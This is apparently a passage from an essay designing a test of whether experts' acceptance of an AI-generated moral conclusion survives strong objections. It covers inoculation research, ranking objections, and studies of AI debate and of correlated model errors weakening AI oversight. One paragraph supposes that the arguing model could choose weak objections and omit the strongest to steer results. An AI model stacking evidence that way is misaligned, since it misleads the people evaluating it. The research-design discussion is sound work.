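Other studies found that reading refutations of some objections could protect a belief against new ones, even without added support for the belief. Vinson reports an experiment by McGuire in which the attack came a week after the defence. An attack alone lowered belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read replies to different objections averaged 8.70 after the attack, and those who had read replies to the same objections did not do significantly better. The students also rated the credibility of the attack's arguments out of 70. Students with no defence gave them about 54, and students who had read replies to the same objections gave them about 45. Replies to different objections lowered the rating by a similar amount. This is the most worrying result for the moral test, because it suggests that seeing one objection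 fail makes other objections look less credible.

McGuire thought that time explained the conflicting results. After a threat, people need a while to find reasons for a belief they have never had to defend, and his single session didn't give them long enough. The supporting messages supplied those reasons. He predicted that protection against new objections would grow for some time and then fade as the motivation wore off. The meta-analysis didn't find this pattern. Resistance was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and it declined after two weeks. Across the 54 tests, replies to objections that differed from those in the later attack protected people as well as replies to the same ones. The meta-analysis also found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat, which is a problem for the theory's first step, in which threat motivates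 people to find reasons. Inoculation seems to work, but perhaps not for the reasons McGuire gave.

His 1961 experiment also compared defences given before the attack with defences given after it, and the overall difference was negligible. Among students who got both supporting arguments and replies, belief was slightly higher when these came after the attack (11.93 against 11.40), but that could easily be chance. All the messages came in one sitting, so the order might matter more if there were a long interval between them. For the moral test, this means that moving the replies from the first text to after the objections wouldn't make them less persuasive, but it would let the organisers record what endorsers think of an objection before they see the model's reply.

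### Whether philosophers are like McGuire's students

Nobody seems to have tested inoculation on philosophers who have just accepted a new moral conclusion, so we can only infer whether these findings transfer. Such a conclusion does resemble a truism in one way, because the philosopher has never had to defend it and has perhaps never heard anyone attack it.

In other ways it is nearly the opposite, because a student who believes in brushing teeth thinks that everyone agrees, while a philosopher who accepts (3) knows that hardly anyone does and that it is open to attack. McGuire doubted that his findings would hold for controversial beliefs. He suggested that people who already know their belief is disputed would make more use of supporting arguments and gain less from added refutations of objections. If he was right, a text that only argues for (3) might also make philosophers fairly resistant,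 and the difference between the two versions would be smaller than it was for the students.

Philosophers are also practised at defending positions. An expert can think of replies within minutes that would have taken a student days, and can think of objections just as fast. Even the students may have been less helpless than McGuire assumed, since those in Foster's pilot wrote as many arguments against truisms as against more disputed claims. McGuire's students also read attacks claiming that modern research was showing the truism to be mistaken, with supposed facts that they couldn't check. An endorser, by contrast, can judge the point about apology by thinking about it, and has less need to rely on a general impression of whether the critics are trustworthy.

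On the other hand, endorsers have believed (3) for only an hour, whereas students have habitually accepted a truism for years, and everyone they know agrees with it. An endorser can drop (3) without giving up anything else they believe, so a strong objection might overcome whatever resistance the first text had built up.

Studies that went beyond unquestioned beliefs had mixed results. Isaacs and Atkins (1972), in *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement Levels*, found that McGuire's predictions held for a truism that people felt little involvement in but failed for one that mattered more to them. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, extended the theory to a disputed belief that people had to defend in a group, and reported results that supported their main hypothesis. In the meta-analysis, greater involvement did not significantly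 increase resistance. Fransen and colleagues note that many later studies used contested topics, so the evidence for inoculation doesn't rest on truisms alone. Truisms are also hard to find now. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original ones on 56 students, none reached the average score of 13 out of 15 that they required of a truism.

A text that includes replies to objections would most likely make philosophers somewhat harder to persuade. Nobody can predict the size of this effect from experiments on students' beliefs about toothbrushing, so the organisers would have to measure it.

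### Better judgment or more suspicion

A text that refutes objections could make endorsers harder to move, and this could be a good thing. Reading a careful reply to the driving case might teach them what a serious objection to (3) would have to show, so that they dismiss bad objections but still accept good ones. Or it might make them warier of all objections.

Researchers who study misinformation argue about the same distinction. Some try to protect people from false news by prebunking, which means teaching them in advance to spot common manipulation tricks. Critics reply that this training may just make people more sceptical, so that they reject more true stories along with the false ones, while defenders maintain that it helps people tell true from false. Fransen and colleagues point out that prebunking differs from McGuire's process, which strengthens a belief that someone already holds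 about one topic. That makes the distinction more important for the moral test, because learning to spot tricks could in principle make someone better at judging any claim, whereas classic inoculation aimed only to keep the belief in place.

To tell the two apart, the organisers would need at least one objection they know is bad. For example, a critic might say that (3) makes every surgeon owe money to patients whose risky operations succeeded. This objection sounds damaging but fails, because premise 1 concerns only risks that people did not consent to, and the patients consented. An endorser who reverses because of it has made a mistake.

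Suppose that among endorsers who read the plain text, 50% reverse when they meet a good objection and 20% reverse when they meet the surgeon, a bad one. Among those who read the text with replies, the figures are 30% and 9%. Fewer of the second group fall for the bad objection, but fewer respond to the good one too. The usual measure for comparing such pairs, *d′*, converts each percentage into its position on a bell curve and takes the distance between the two. It is about 0.8 for both groups, so the second group is no better at telling the objections apart and just needs more persuading before it reverses. If the figures with replies had been 50% and 5%, *d′* would have been about 1.6, and the replies would have made readers better at telling the objections apart.

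This affects how the organisers should interpret endorsers keeping (3) after reading the objections. If replies improve judgment, endorsers who keep (3) after a good text are more trustworthy than those who keep it after a plain one. If replies only raise suspicion, the organisers learn less from endorsers keeping it, and having resisted the objections may make those endorsers more certain. Good objections are also harder to identify than bad ones. The organisers might wrongly believe that the point about apology is decisive, in which case the endorsers who ignored it were right.

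### What experts should read first, and how long to wait

The organisers could give everyone a text without objections. Endorsers would then come to the second round with no prepared replies, and if many of them kept (3), it would be harder to attribute that to inoculation. But the experts would be judging a worse argument than the model could have written. Some would reject (3) because of the driving case, which a single sentence could have answered, and some endorsers would reverse in the second round for the same reason. A test meant to find sound conclusions shouldn't reject them because of objections that are easy to answer.

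Giving everyone a text with objections and replies lets the model make its best case, and it is closer to how philosophers normally meet an argument. But it also gives the model some control over the second round. The model could pick weak objections, refute them decisively and never mention the point about apology. Critics could limit this by choosing the objections the model has to answer. In any case, the organisers should record which second-round objections the first text has already dealt with. They should report survival separately for old and new objections, because an endorser who holds out against the one about driving may only be remembering the model's reply.

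Random assignment is the better choice if there are enough experts. The organisers would write two versions that differ only in the passages on objections, give each to a random half of the panel, and compare how many experts in each half accept (3) at the end. This wouldn't prevent inoculation, but it would show roughly how large the effect was. With about 200 endorsers split evenly, and true reversal rates of 50% and 34%, the organisers would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting a statistically significant result. With 21 endorsers they would have almost no chance. A small panel would do better to read one version, with objections that critics had chosen. The organisers would then have to admit that they couldn't separate the effect of the text from the strength of the argument.

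The gap before the second round matters less than McGuire expected, at least within the first two weeks. Waiting longer should weaken the inoculation, but the experts will also forget parts of the argument, and more of them will drop out. Fransen and colleagues wanted 844 students to attend a second session within a week, for money or course credit, but about a fifth never came or came too late. Philosophers with teaching and deadlines may be no more reliable. If the organisers ask endorsers to rate (3) twice, a week apart, before showing them any objection, they could send the objections two weeks after the second rating. By then the model's replies would be three weeks old, and the endorsers would need to reread the argument for (3), preferably in a copy without the replies.

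## Assembling the strongest objections, by hand and with a second model

Before the second round, the organisers have to choose which objections to show the endorsers of (3). If they choose poor ones, nearly everyone will keep (3), and the organisers will learn only that endorsers can resist poor objections. "The strongest objection" can mean the one that persuades the most readers, the one that would do the most damage if it were right, or the one with the best support, and these are often different objections.

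### What "strongest" means

The objection about surgeons and their patients is mistaken, but it is persuasive because a reader can immediately picture the absurd bill and may forget that the patients consented.

A different critic might say that you can't wrong people without affecting them, and that the walkers went home unaffected. If that is right, premise 1 is false, and it's hard to see why the rifleman should pay anybody. But it would also mean that a man who secretly reads his neighbour's diary does her no wrong as long as she never finds out, which few people believe. Critics might also complain that nobody can say how much money each walker should get. That is surely true, but it does little to weaken the argument, because courts also struggle to put a price on pain and still make people pay for causing it.

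The test needs the objections that should most lower a careful endorser's confidence. How much an objection should lower it depends on how likely the objection is to be right and how much confidence the endorser would lose if it were. For example, the first-round endorser who was 90% confident in (3) would have fallen to about 68% on learning that the step from repair to payment fails. The other figures in this table are invented.

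| Objection | Chance that it is right | Confidence in (3) if it is right | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons would owe their patients money | 2% | 20% | 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 points |
| You can't wrong people you don't affect | 15% | 10% | 0.15 × 80 = 12 points |
| Nobody can say how much to pay | 95% | 88% | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points |
| "Repair" may mean an apology | 70% | 68% | 0.70 × 22 = 15.4 points |

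The point about apology lowers expected confidence the most, although it is neither the most damaging objection nor the best supported. For the endorser who relied almost entirely on the model's argument, confidence would fall from 70% to about 5% if the objection succeeded, and the expected drop is about 46 points.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, all rated by hand. Each critique has two scores from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how central the attacked issue is to the position, and strength measures how successfully the critique attacks that issue. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues advise using only the product of the two scores, because it is often ambiguous which score a fault should lower.

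One of their examples is an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique full marks for centrality, since the argument would fail if it were right, but 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, presumably because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critique targets the second premise, which in effect means that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It got full marks for both centrality and strength.

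### Collecting and merging

No one has published objections to (3), because no one held it before. But philosophers have long debated whether imposing a risk on people wrongs them if they come to no harm, and legal scholars have long debated what compensation is for, so the organisers can start with the literature on each premise. The experts who rejected (3) in the first round are the most convenient human opponents, because they have already read the argument closely and written down why it didn't convince them. The endorsers' answers to "What would change your mind?" belong on the list of objections too.

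The second model's objections depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. Besides the leading models, Zhu and Lazar tested four small ones. The small models' analyses of a moral case met only 54 to 58% of the philosophers' grading criteria, but their lists of criteria for judging such an analysis covered 81 to 86%. The organisers should therefore ask for a list of objections to each premise and to the step from the premises to (3). A single critical essay would probably leave out many of the objections the model could have produced.

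The combined list will contain the same objection many times in different words. Zhu and Lazar had this problem with their criteria and used software that represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers. They counted two criteria as the same if their similarity was above 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. They warn that criteria above this threshold can still differ and criteria below it can express the same concern, so they also had a model read the full lists.

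For the moral test, a person should decide whether two objections are duplicates. A good rule is that they are if the same reply would answer both. Software would treat "Every driver would owe money to half the town" and "a drunk driver would owe money to everyone he swerved past" as nearly identical, but the reply that premise 1 concerns only serious risks answers the first and not the second. The organisers should also split any objection that makes two separate points, because an endorser may have a reply to only one, and a single answer wouldn't show which.

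### Asking the people who hold the objection

A steelmanned objection has to be one that its defenders would recognise, so some of them need to read it. One way to check is the economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test", which someone passes by stating an opposing view so well that people who hold it can't tell them from a real believer. The organisers could mix the second model's version of the point about apology with versions by scholars who think that compensation is only for losses, then ask other scholars who share that view to pick out the model's version.

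The philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of Rapoport's rules sets a higher standard. Before criticising a view, you should restate it so clearly and fairly that its holder wishes they had put it that way. The organisers could apply this by having someone who holds the objection approve or rewrite each draft.

Approval is the better check, because scholars may spot the impostor by its style. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, but report that model-written critiques were often obvious. Whichever check the organisers use, one editor should rewrite all the objections in the same plain style and at roughly the same length before anyone compares them.

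Some of the second model's objections may have no defenders, since they could be as new as (3) itself. The organisers shouldn't discard them for that reason. It would be enough if one expert, after reading the objection, were willing to defend it. If even the experts who rejected (3) won't defend it, the organisers can probably leave it out.

### Ranking by comparison

An endorser can't think carefully about thirty objections. To choose a few, the organisers can show judges two objections at a time, without saying who wrote them, and ask which should do more to lower the confidence of someone who accepts (3). This is easier than having judges score each objection out of ten, because judges use such scales differently. Asking which objection is more convincing would bring back the problem with the surgeon. The judges can be experts from outside the panel, but not endorsers, who would then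 see the objections too early.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each objection a strength, *s*, and says that the probability of judges preferring objection *i* to objection *j* is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Suppose 30 judges compare each pair of three objections to (3).

| Pair | Judges' preferences | Formula, with strengths 6, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
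| Apology against drunk driver | 18 to 12 | 6 / (6 + 4) = 60% |
| Drunk driver against surgeon | 24 to 6 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |
| Apology against surgeon | 26 to 4 | 6 / (6 + 1) = 86% |

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the surgeon can have a strength of 1. The drunk driver beat the surgeon 24 to 6, so its strength is 4. The point about apology beat the drunk driver 18 to 12, so its strength is 1.5 times as great, or 6. These values predict that about 26 of the 30 judges would prefer the point about apology to the surgeon, as they did. If the judges had split evenly on that pair, no set of strengths would have fitted all three results, and the organisers might suspect that judges were using different meanings of "strongest". In practice a program estimates all the strengths together, choosing the values that make the recorded preferences most probable.

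The ranking also needs enough judges. If two objections were equally good, 30 judges would split 18 to 12 or more unevenly about one time in three, so this result doesn't show that the point about apology is better than the drunk driver objection.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, used the same formula to compare moral analyses by six AI models with analyses by non-philosophers. They recruited 590 online raters and planned to compare each of the 21 possible pairs eight times on each of 12 stories. GPT-4o scored 0.33 higher than the human answers, on the formula's logarithmic scale, at picking out the morally relevant features of a story. Its strength was therefore about 1.39 times theirs, which means raters should prefer it about 58% of the time. On average, 72% of raters agreed on the winner of a comparison.

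Lazar, who worked on that study, has since written that length and style often sway such preferences, which is another reason to use expert judges and texts of equal length. Ten objections make 45 pairs. With eight judgments per pair, 40 judges would each make nine comparisons, which is feasible.

The organisers should put forward the best few rebutting objections and the best few undercutting ones, rather than simply taking the top of the list. Judges may find counterexamples such as the drunk driver easier to appreciate than a complaint about the meaning of "repair", so the highest places could all go to rebutting objections. Someone who accepts (3) purely because of the model's argument would then never learn what is wrong with that argument. If the top objections were all undercutting, an endorser with independent reasons for (3) could agree with every one and still reasonably accept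 it.

### Critics who mean it

A critic may attack (3) because they think it is false or because they were assigned to. Sincere critics have usually thought about their objection for some time and heard replies to it. Assigned critics may stop at the first objection they find, and endorsers may take an objection less seriously if they know the critic was assigned to make it. But assigned critics can look for faults in an argument even when they like its conclusion. This is useful because, if most experts like (3), there might be few sincere critics to ask.

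The second model will always be an assigned critic to some extent, because the organisers tell it to object. Lazar notes that current models easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a moral problem. He thinks coherence across many cases would give people more confidence that a model's justifications reflect what drives its judgments.

A similar difference between sincere and assigned critics may exist in models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared models arguing for positions that matched or conflicted with their prior views on subjective questions, and found that they were more persuasive when the positions matched. But the judge was another model, and the design gave no way to check whether its verdicts were accurate. The result therefore concerns persuasiveness, which is the sense of "strongest" that matters least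 for this test.

The organisers can still make use of it with little effort. They could ask several models whether (3) is true, and record the answers, before asking any of them for objections. If a model rejects (3) at that stage and gives the same objection as its reason, then at least it didn't produce the objection only to fill a list.

### Whether models can find good objections

Most tests of models' moral abilities don't address this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts on cases, and 75% compared verdicts with a reference answer. Only 48% asked for justifications, and 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of the reference answer.

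*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) comes closest to testing what the second model would have to do. It started from simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model wrote a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. The model challenged the definition of a game by describing a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it, and all the human raters thought this a good counterexample. It challenged a definition of a neighbour as someone in close proximity by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The raters rejected that one because two miles can be close in the countryside.

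Five raters with training in philosophy or linguistics, including both researchers, judged 60 counterexamples generated by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. On average, they accepted 32%. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human rater and the model, the human rejected a counterexample the model accepted.

The raters didn't agree well with each other either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the items, only modestly better than chance. Still, as a rough guide, if the second model's objections to (3) hold up at the same 32% rate, the organisers will need around 30 candidates to find ten good ones. Cooper and colleagues' raters took 5 to 15 minutes for each short critique, so screening would take each reader several hours. Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the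 experiment with them.

The model also did worse as the definitions improved. By its own generous ratings, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17 to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards were. Showing it all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made no difference. In the version of the test where the model's argument already answers the obvious objections, the second model will likewise have to find less obvious ones, and it may mostly produce objections that sound plausible but fail.

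Zhu and Lazar's count of the considerations that only models or only philosophers listed looks more encouraging, because the models listed more, but many of theirs would be of little use as objections. The largest group, with 2,559 from models and 542 from philosophers, concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting reasoning to a conclusion and presenting both sides of a dilemma fairly. Another group, with 829 from models and 285 from philosophers, concerned humility about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Without these two groups, the models' lead falls to about 1.4 to 1. The philosophers listed slightly more considerations about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people wouldn't count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

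Their checklists also don't separate good models from weak ones very well. After they rewrote the philosophers' criteria to be more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would find the one objection that matters.

The other work from Lazar's group has a similar limit, because it tested whether models could find facts that were already in the text. In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues hid the morally relevant facts of a story among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Lazar reports that in a later study with 1,000 cases, models picked out much the same facts with and without the distractions, although a very small model failed badly. The driver who owes money to half the town is not mentioned in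 the argument for (3), so a critic has to think of him.

### Whether models can judge objections

The best models of 2025 are good enough to put a long list of objections in rough order for human readers, which could save the organisers time. Cooper and colleagues compared how models and the study's main human rater ordered critiques of the same position. They measured error by how often a model put two critiques in the wrong order, counting a mistake more when the human scores were further apart. Random ordering had an error of 0.173. The best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090. Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference.

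The models also made mistakes that would matter a great deal in the moral test. Claude Opus 4 called the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument "excellent" and gave it 0.9 both for strength and overall, while the experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A model that screened objections this way could fill the second round with objections like the surgeon one.

In the whole dataset, 478 of the critiques came from models, and these were disproportionately weak. This doesn't show that models usually write weak critiques, because the researchers deliberately added model-written critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, and some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The dataset therefore has more than its share of bad critiques that look good, but those are the ones the organisers most need to keep out.

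### Experiments with two opposing models

A second model that writes objections to the first model's argument turns the test into something like a debate. Researchers have run debates between models on questions with known answers, to test whether hearing both sides helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge when the debaters had no hidden text. The moral test is closer to this second arrangement, since the endorsers can read everything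 the models can.

The newest experiment also had no hidden text, but its human judges did benefit from debate. People made 507 decisions about statements on ten scientific and technological developments outside their expertise. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the single-judge experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who picked the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Results were mixed when weaker models served as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance.

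This is only modest support for showing endorsers objections. After the debate, more than four in ten judges still chose the wrong one of two statements, when guessing would get half right. The debate was about known facts, so the researchers could make sure that someone argued for the true statement. In the moral test, if (3) is false, nothing guarantees that the second model will find the reason why.

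*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more effective than a single AI adviser. The study used claims about COVID-19 and human judges who either accepted the scientific consensus or doubted it. When a single adviser argued against what judges believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among judges who accepted the consensus it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. An endorser who reads only objections is in the same position, which is another reason for endorsers to reread the model's argument in the second round.

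### When both models miss the same objection

A second model is useful only if it can catch problems that the first one missed, but both models learned from much of the same text. If that text rarely distinguishes apologising to people from paying them, the first model may confuse the two when arguing for (3), and the second may miss the mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree often even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. Both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be right or wrong together 82% of the time. The measure that Goel and colleagues started from subtracts this expected agreement:

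similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models were right or wrong together on 94% of questions, their similarity would be (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence.

They applied it to 130 models answering multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, including those from different developers. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to theirs, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

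The overlap could badly weaken the moral test. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of missing the point about apology. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss it 9% of the time. With a similarity of 0.5, both would miss it about 20% of the time. The organisers need the second model only when the first has missed the point, and in those cases the second model would also miss it about 65% of the time, rather than 30%.

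Nobody knows the figures for moral arguments. Goel and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and left free text to later work, and the models they tested are now old. They also measured a correlation without showing what causes it. But a shared mistake in a moral argument would be harder to notice than one in a multiple-choice test, which has an answer key.

The simplest remedy is to take the second model from a different developer. This should help somewhat, but Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers are growing more similar too, and variety can lower quality. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, a mixture of models from three companies produced valid counterexamples 21% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.5 alone, probably because Opus was more capable than the mixture. To choose more directly, the organisers could give several capable models some published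 moral arguments with well-known flaws, see which flaws each model misses, and pick a second model that finds those the first misses.

Human critics are a better protection because they are less likely to share the models' blind spots. Even on the measure that favoured models most, philosophers listed considerations that GPT-5.4 missed. They were more likely than the models to mention general duties and rights, and effects on careers, institutions and relationships. The organisers should have the critics write their objections before seeing the second model's list. Otherwise the list will steer their attention, and they may miss the same things the model did.

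Philosophers have also read many of the same books, and models were trained on those books. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the ethical frameworks in the evaluations they surveyed came from Western philosophy and psychology. Two of the few exceptions drew on Sanskrit moral tales and on traditional Chinese culture. A model's ignorance of other traditions could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. For the risk argument, the organisers could ask a scholar of Islamic or Jewish law how that tradition treats danger that injures nobody, and ask a restorative justice practitioner what "repair" means when the people involved have to agree on it. Either might find a fault in premise 2 that the panel and both models had overlooked, and asking them before the second round begins would take little effort.

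## Running the second round

The organisers now have the endorsers' first answers and a short list of objections, say two that rebut (3) and two that undercut the argument for it. After reading the objections, some endorsers will change their minds because an objection is good and others for unrelated reasons. Whether anyone can tell these endorsers apart depends on how the organisers design the session and the comparison groups.

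### The session

The session takes place three weeks after the endorsers first read the argument, and it has six steps.

1. Restate. The endorser rereads the argument in a copy without the model's replies, puts it away, and writes it out in their own words.
2. Read. The endorser reads the objections one at a time, in random order.
3. Answer. After each objection, the endorser writes a reply or admits to having none.
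4. Rate. The endorser gives each reply a mark from 0 to 10 for how well it meets the objection.
5. Answer the first-round questions again. The wording and order are the same as before, and the endorser can't see their earlier answers.
6. Answer them once more, four weeks later, without seeing the objections again.

Having endorsers restate the argument identifies those who never accepted (3), such as someone who writes that the rifleman "has to make amends" and means an apology. The organisers should clear this up before showing any objections, and count anyone who withdraws at that stage separately.

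There is some evidence that endorsers should write their own replies. In *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002) played a four-minute speech against the death penalty to 72 psychology students who favoured it. They then asked the students to copy out four statements as if these were their own responses, on the pretext of collecting handwriting samples. Students who copied neutral remarks moved 3.43 points against the death penalty on a 9-point scale. Those who copied counterarguments, such as that the risk of executing an innocent person is negligible, moved 2.66 points, which was not significantly less. Another thirty students heard the speech and copied nothing, and they moved only 0.90 points. Half of them came up with at least one counterargument themselves, and those who came up with more moved less.

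Cameron and colleagues think that the supplied counterarguments kept students from finding better ones. That is plausible, but the groups had only about 12 students each, and the thirty came later, so students weren't randomly assigned to copy or not. Two of the "neutral" remarks also repeated the professor's arguments, which may be why that group moved furthest. Even so, it seems safer to give endorsers a blank page than a list of ready-made replies. Students who copied expressions of irritation, such as being "quite annoyed" by the speaker's argument, moved only 0.89 points. People who are annoyed can hold on to a belief whatever its merits, so the objections should be polite.

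Endorsers will probably mark their own replies generously. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, found that people who had made a decision in a moral dilemma rated reasons for it more favourably than reasons against it. Outside judges should therefore mark the replies too, without knowing whether the writer kept (3). Suppose an endorser answers the point about apology with "An apology to strangers who never noticed is worthless" and gives this 9 out of 10, and the judges give it 3. That endorser's "yes" deserves less trust than one from an endorser whose replies also convinced the judges.

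An endorser who admits they have no reply may still be reasonable to keep (3), as the one who started at 90% would be after the point about apology. The organisers can compare the confidence an endorser reports in step 5 with the confidence implied by their first-round answers.

The last step is included because people may give in when faced with a good objection and return to their view by the next morning, or defend (3) in the session and doubt it later. The organisers should decide beforehand which answer is the main result, and report both. They should count a move from "yes" to "unsure" as a reversal.

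### Text or conversation

The organisers could have a critic talk to each endorser instead of handing out texts. A critic can notice when someone misunderstands an objection and press them when a reply is vague. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used interviews like this to study how people judge harmless acts that break a taboo. The interviewer rebutted people's reasons for condemning an act, and most still condemned it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) describe it as staying committed to a judgment after admitting that one can't support it. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, they offer an explanation in which people do have reasons.

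Conversation makes the results harder to compare, because no two endorsers would hear quite the same objection. A charming critic might get more reversals than a dull one with the same arguments. Groups discussing a moral dilemma also don't typically converge, though a strong argument can change someone's mind on a moral issue, according to Mercier, Castelain, Hamid and Marín-Picado, as reported in the introduction to the essay collection *Moral Inferences*. An AI critic would be cheaper and more consistent than a human one, but chatbots have raised or lowered people's moral ratings when instructed to, so a reversal might be due to the AI's conversational skill.

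Written objections suit the test better than conversation, and the organisers can recover some of the benefits of conversation by letting a critic read each reply and send back one follow-up of at most 100 words. If the endorser wrote that an apology to strangers is worthless, the critic might ask why money would be worth more to them as repair, when it also comes from a stranger and is for a danger they never noticed. The endorser then gets a last chance to answer.

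### Whether the model may reply

It seems fair to let the model that argued for (3) defend it, because an endorser may miss a good reply that the model could easily supply, and the test would then reject a sound conclusion. But the model is also a skilled advocate, and if it answers every objection before the endorser has thought about it, the organisers will learn how well the model argues and very little about what the endorser can work out alone.

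The organisers can get both results by delaying the model's replies. Endorsers first go through steps 1 to 5 alone. A random half of them then read the model's replies, each paired with a rejoinder of the same length from the critic, and answer the questions again. Suppose 30% reverse when working alone, and a third of those who then read the exchange return to (3). The organisers would report a reversal rate of 30% without help and 20% with it, and they could read the replies that brought people back to see whether their arguments were sound. The critic should have the last word in some copies and the model in others, in case people favour whoever spoke last.

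### Comparison groups

A reversal rate of 30% means little on its own, so the organisers need comparison groups that each differ from the main group in only one respect, as far as possible. They should divide the endorsers at random after the first round, with equal numbers of confident and hesitant endorsers in each group.

| Group | What its members do | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
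| No objections | Answer the questions again | Spontaneous change |
| Weak objections | Go through all the steps with objections that fail | The effect of attention and effort |
| Strong objections | Go through all the steps with the best objections | The effect of good objections |
| Objections first | Read the objections before the argument | The effect of order |
| Seeded argument | Go through all the steps for an argument with a planted flaw | How often bad conclusions survive |

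The test needs a group without objections because moral judgments are unstable even when nothing happens between rounds. It also needs the weak-objection group because the session itself may change people's views. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, even though nobody had argued with them. Endorsers who spend an hour writing about the rifleman might also come to see him differently.

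Suppose 12% of participants reverse their conclusion after seeing no objections, 17% after weak ones and 30% after strong ones. Then 5 points come from the extra attention, or from people falling for bad objections, and 13 come from the quality of the strong objections. The weak objections should match the strong ones in number and length, and shouldn't be silly. The surgeon objection would do. The organisers can't show this group the strong objections afterwards and treat the result as equivalent, because rebutting the weak ones will have given participants practice at defending their conclusion (3).

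The organisers need to recruit the objections-first group from experts who haven't read the argument, which rules out the endorsers. They have to compare the percentage of all experts in each group who accept (3) at the end. The objections-first group also needs a bare list of the premises and the conclusion before the objections, because an undercutting objection such as "Repair may mean an apology" is unintelligible to someone who has never seen premise 2. If 20% of this group ends up accepting (3), against 28% of those who read the argument first, then some of the support depends on the order in which experts read the argument and the objections.

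A seeded argument needs a conclusion that the organisers are confident is false, and a flaw that some experts will miss. One candidate is related to the risk argument. The rifleman's wrong lies in his decision to fire, and he made the same decision whether or not he hit anyone. He therefore owes each walker what he would have owed had he shot them. This conclusion would require him to compensate people for injuries they never suffered. The flaw is the assumption that what he owes depends only on his decision, when it also depends on the damage. Philosophers who think luck shouldn't affect blame might well accept that assumption at first.

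The people and models who collect objections to a seeded argument mustn't know about the flaw. Otherwise they would target it, and the test would look better at catching bad conclusions than it is. The organisers should try out candidate arguments on other experts, since an argument that fools nobody produces no endorsers. They should tell the endorsers about the flaw once the last answers are in. A later calculation uses the rate at which seeded conclusions survive to judge how much weight to give the survival of (3).

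### When the first answer affects the second

Every endorser has already told the organisers that they accept (3), and this may make them slower to give it up. People expect moral views to stay the same. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* points out that nobody criticises a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and not the next would seem inconsistent unless they had a good reason. Comparing the groups above can't reveal this effect if all of them gave a first answer.

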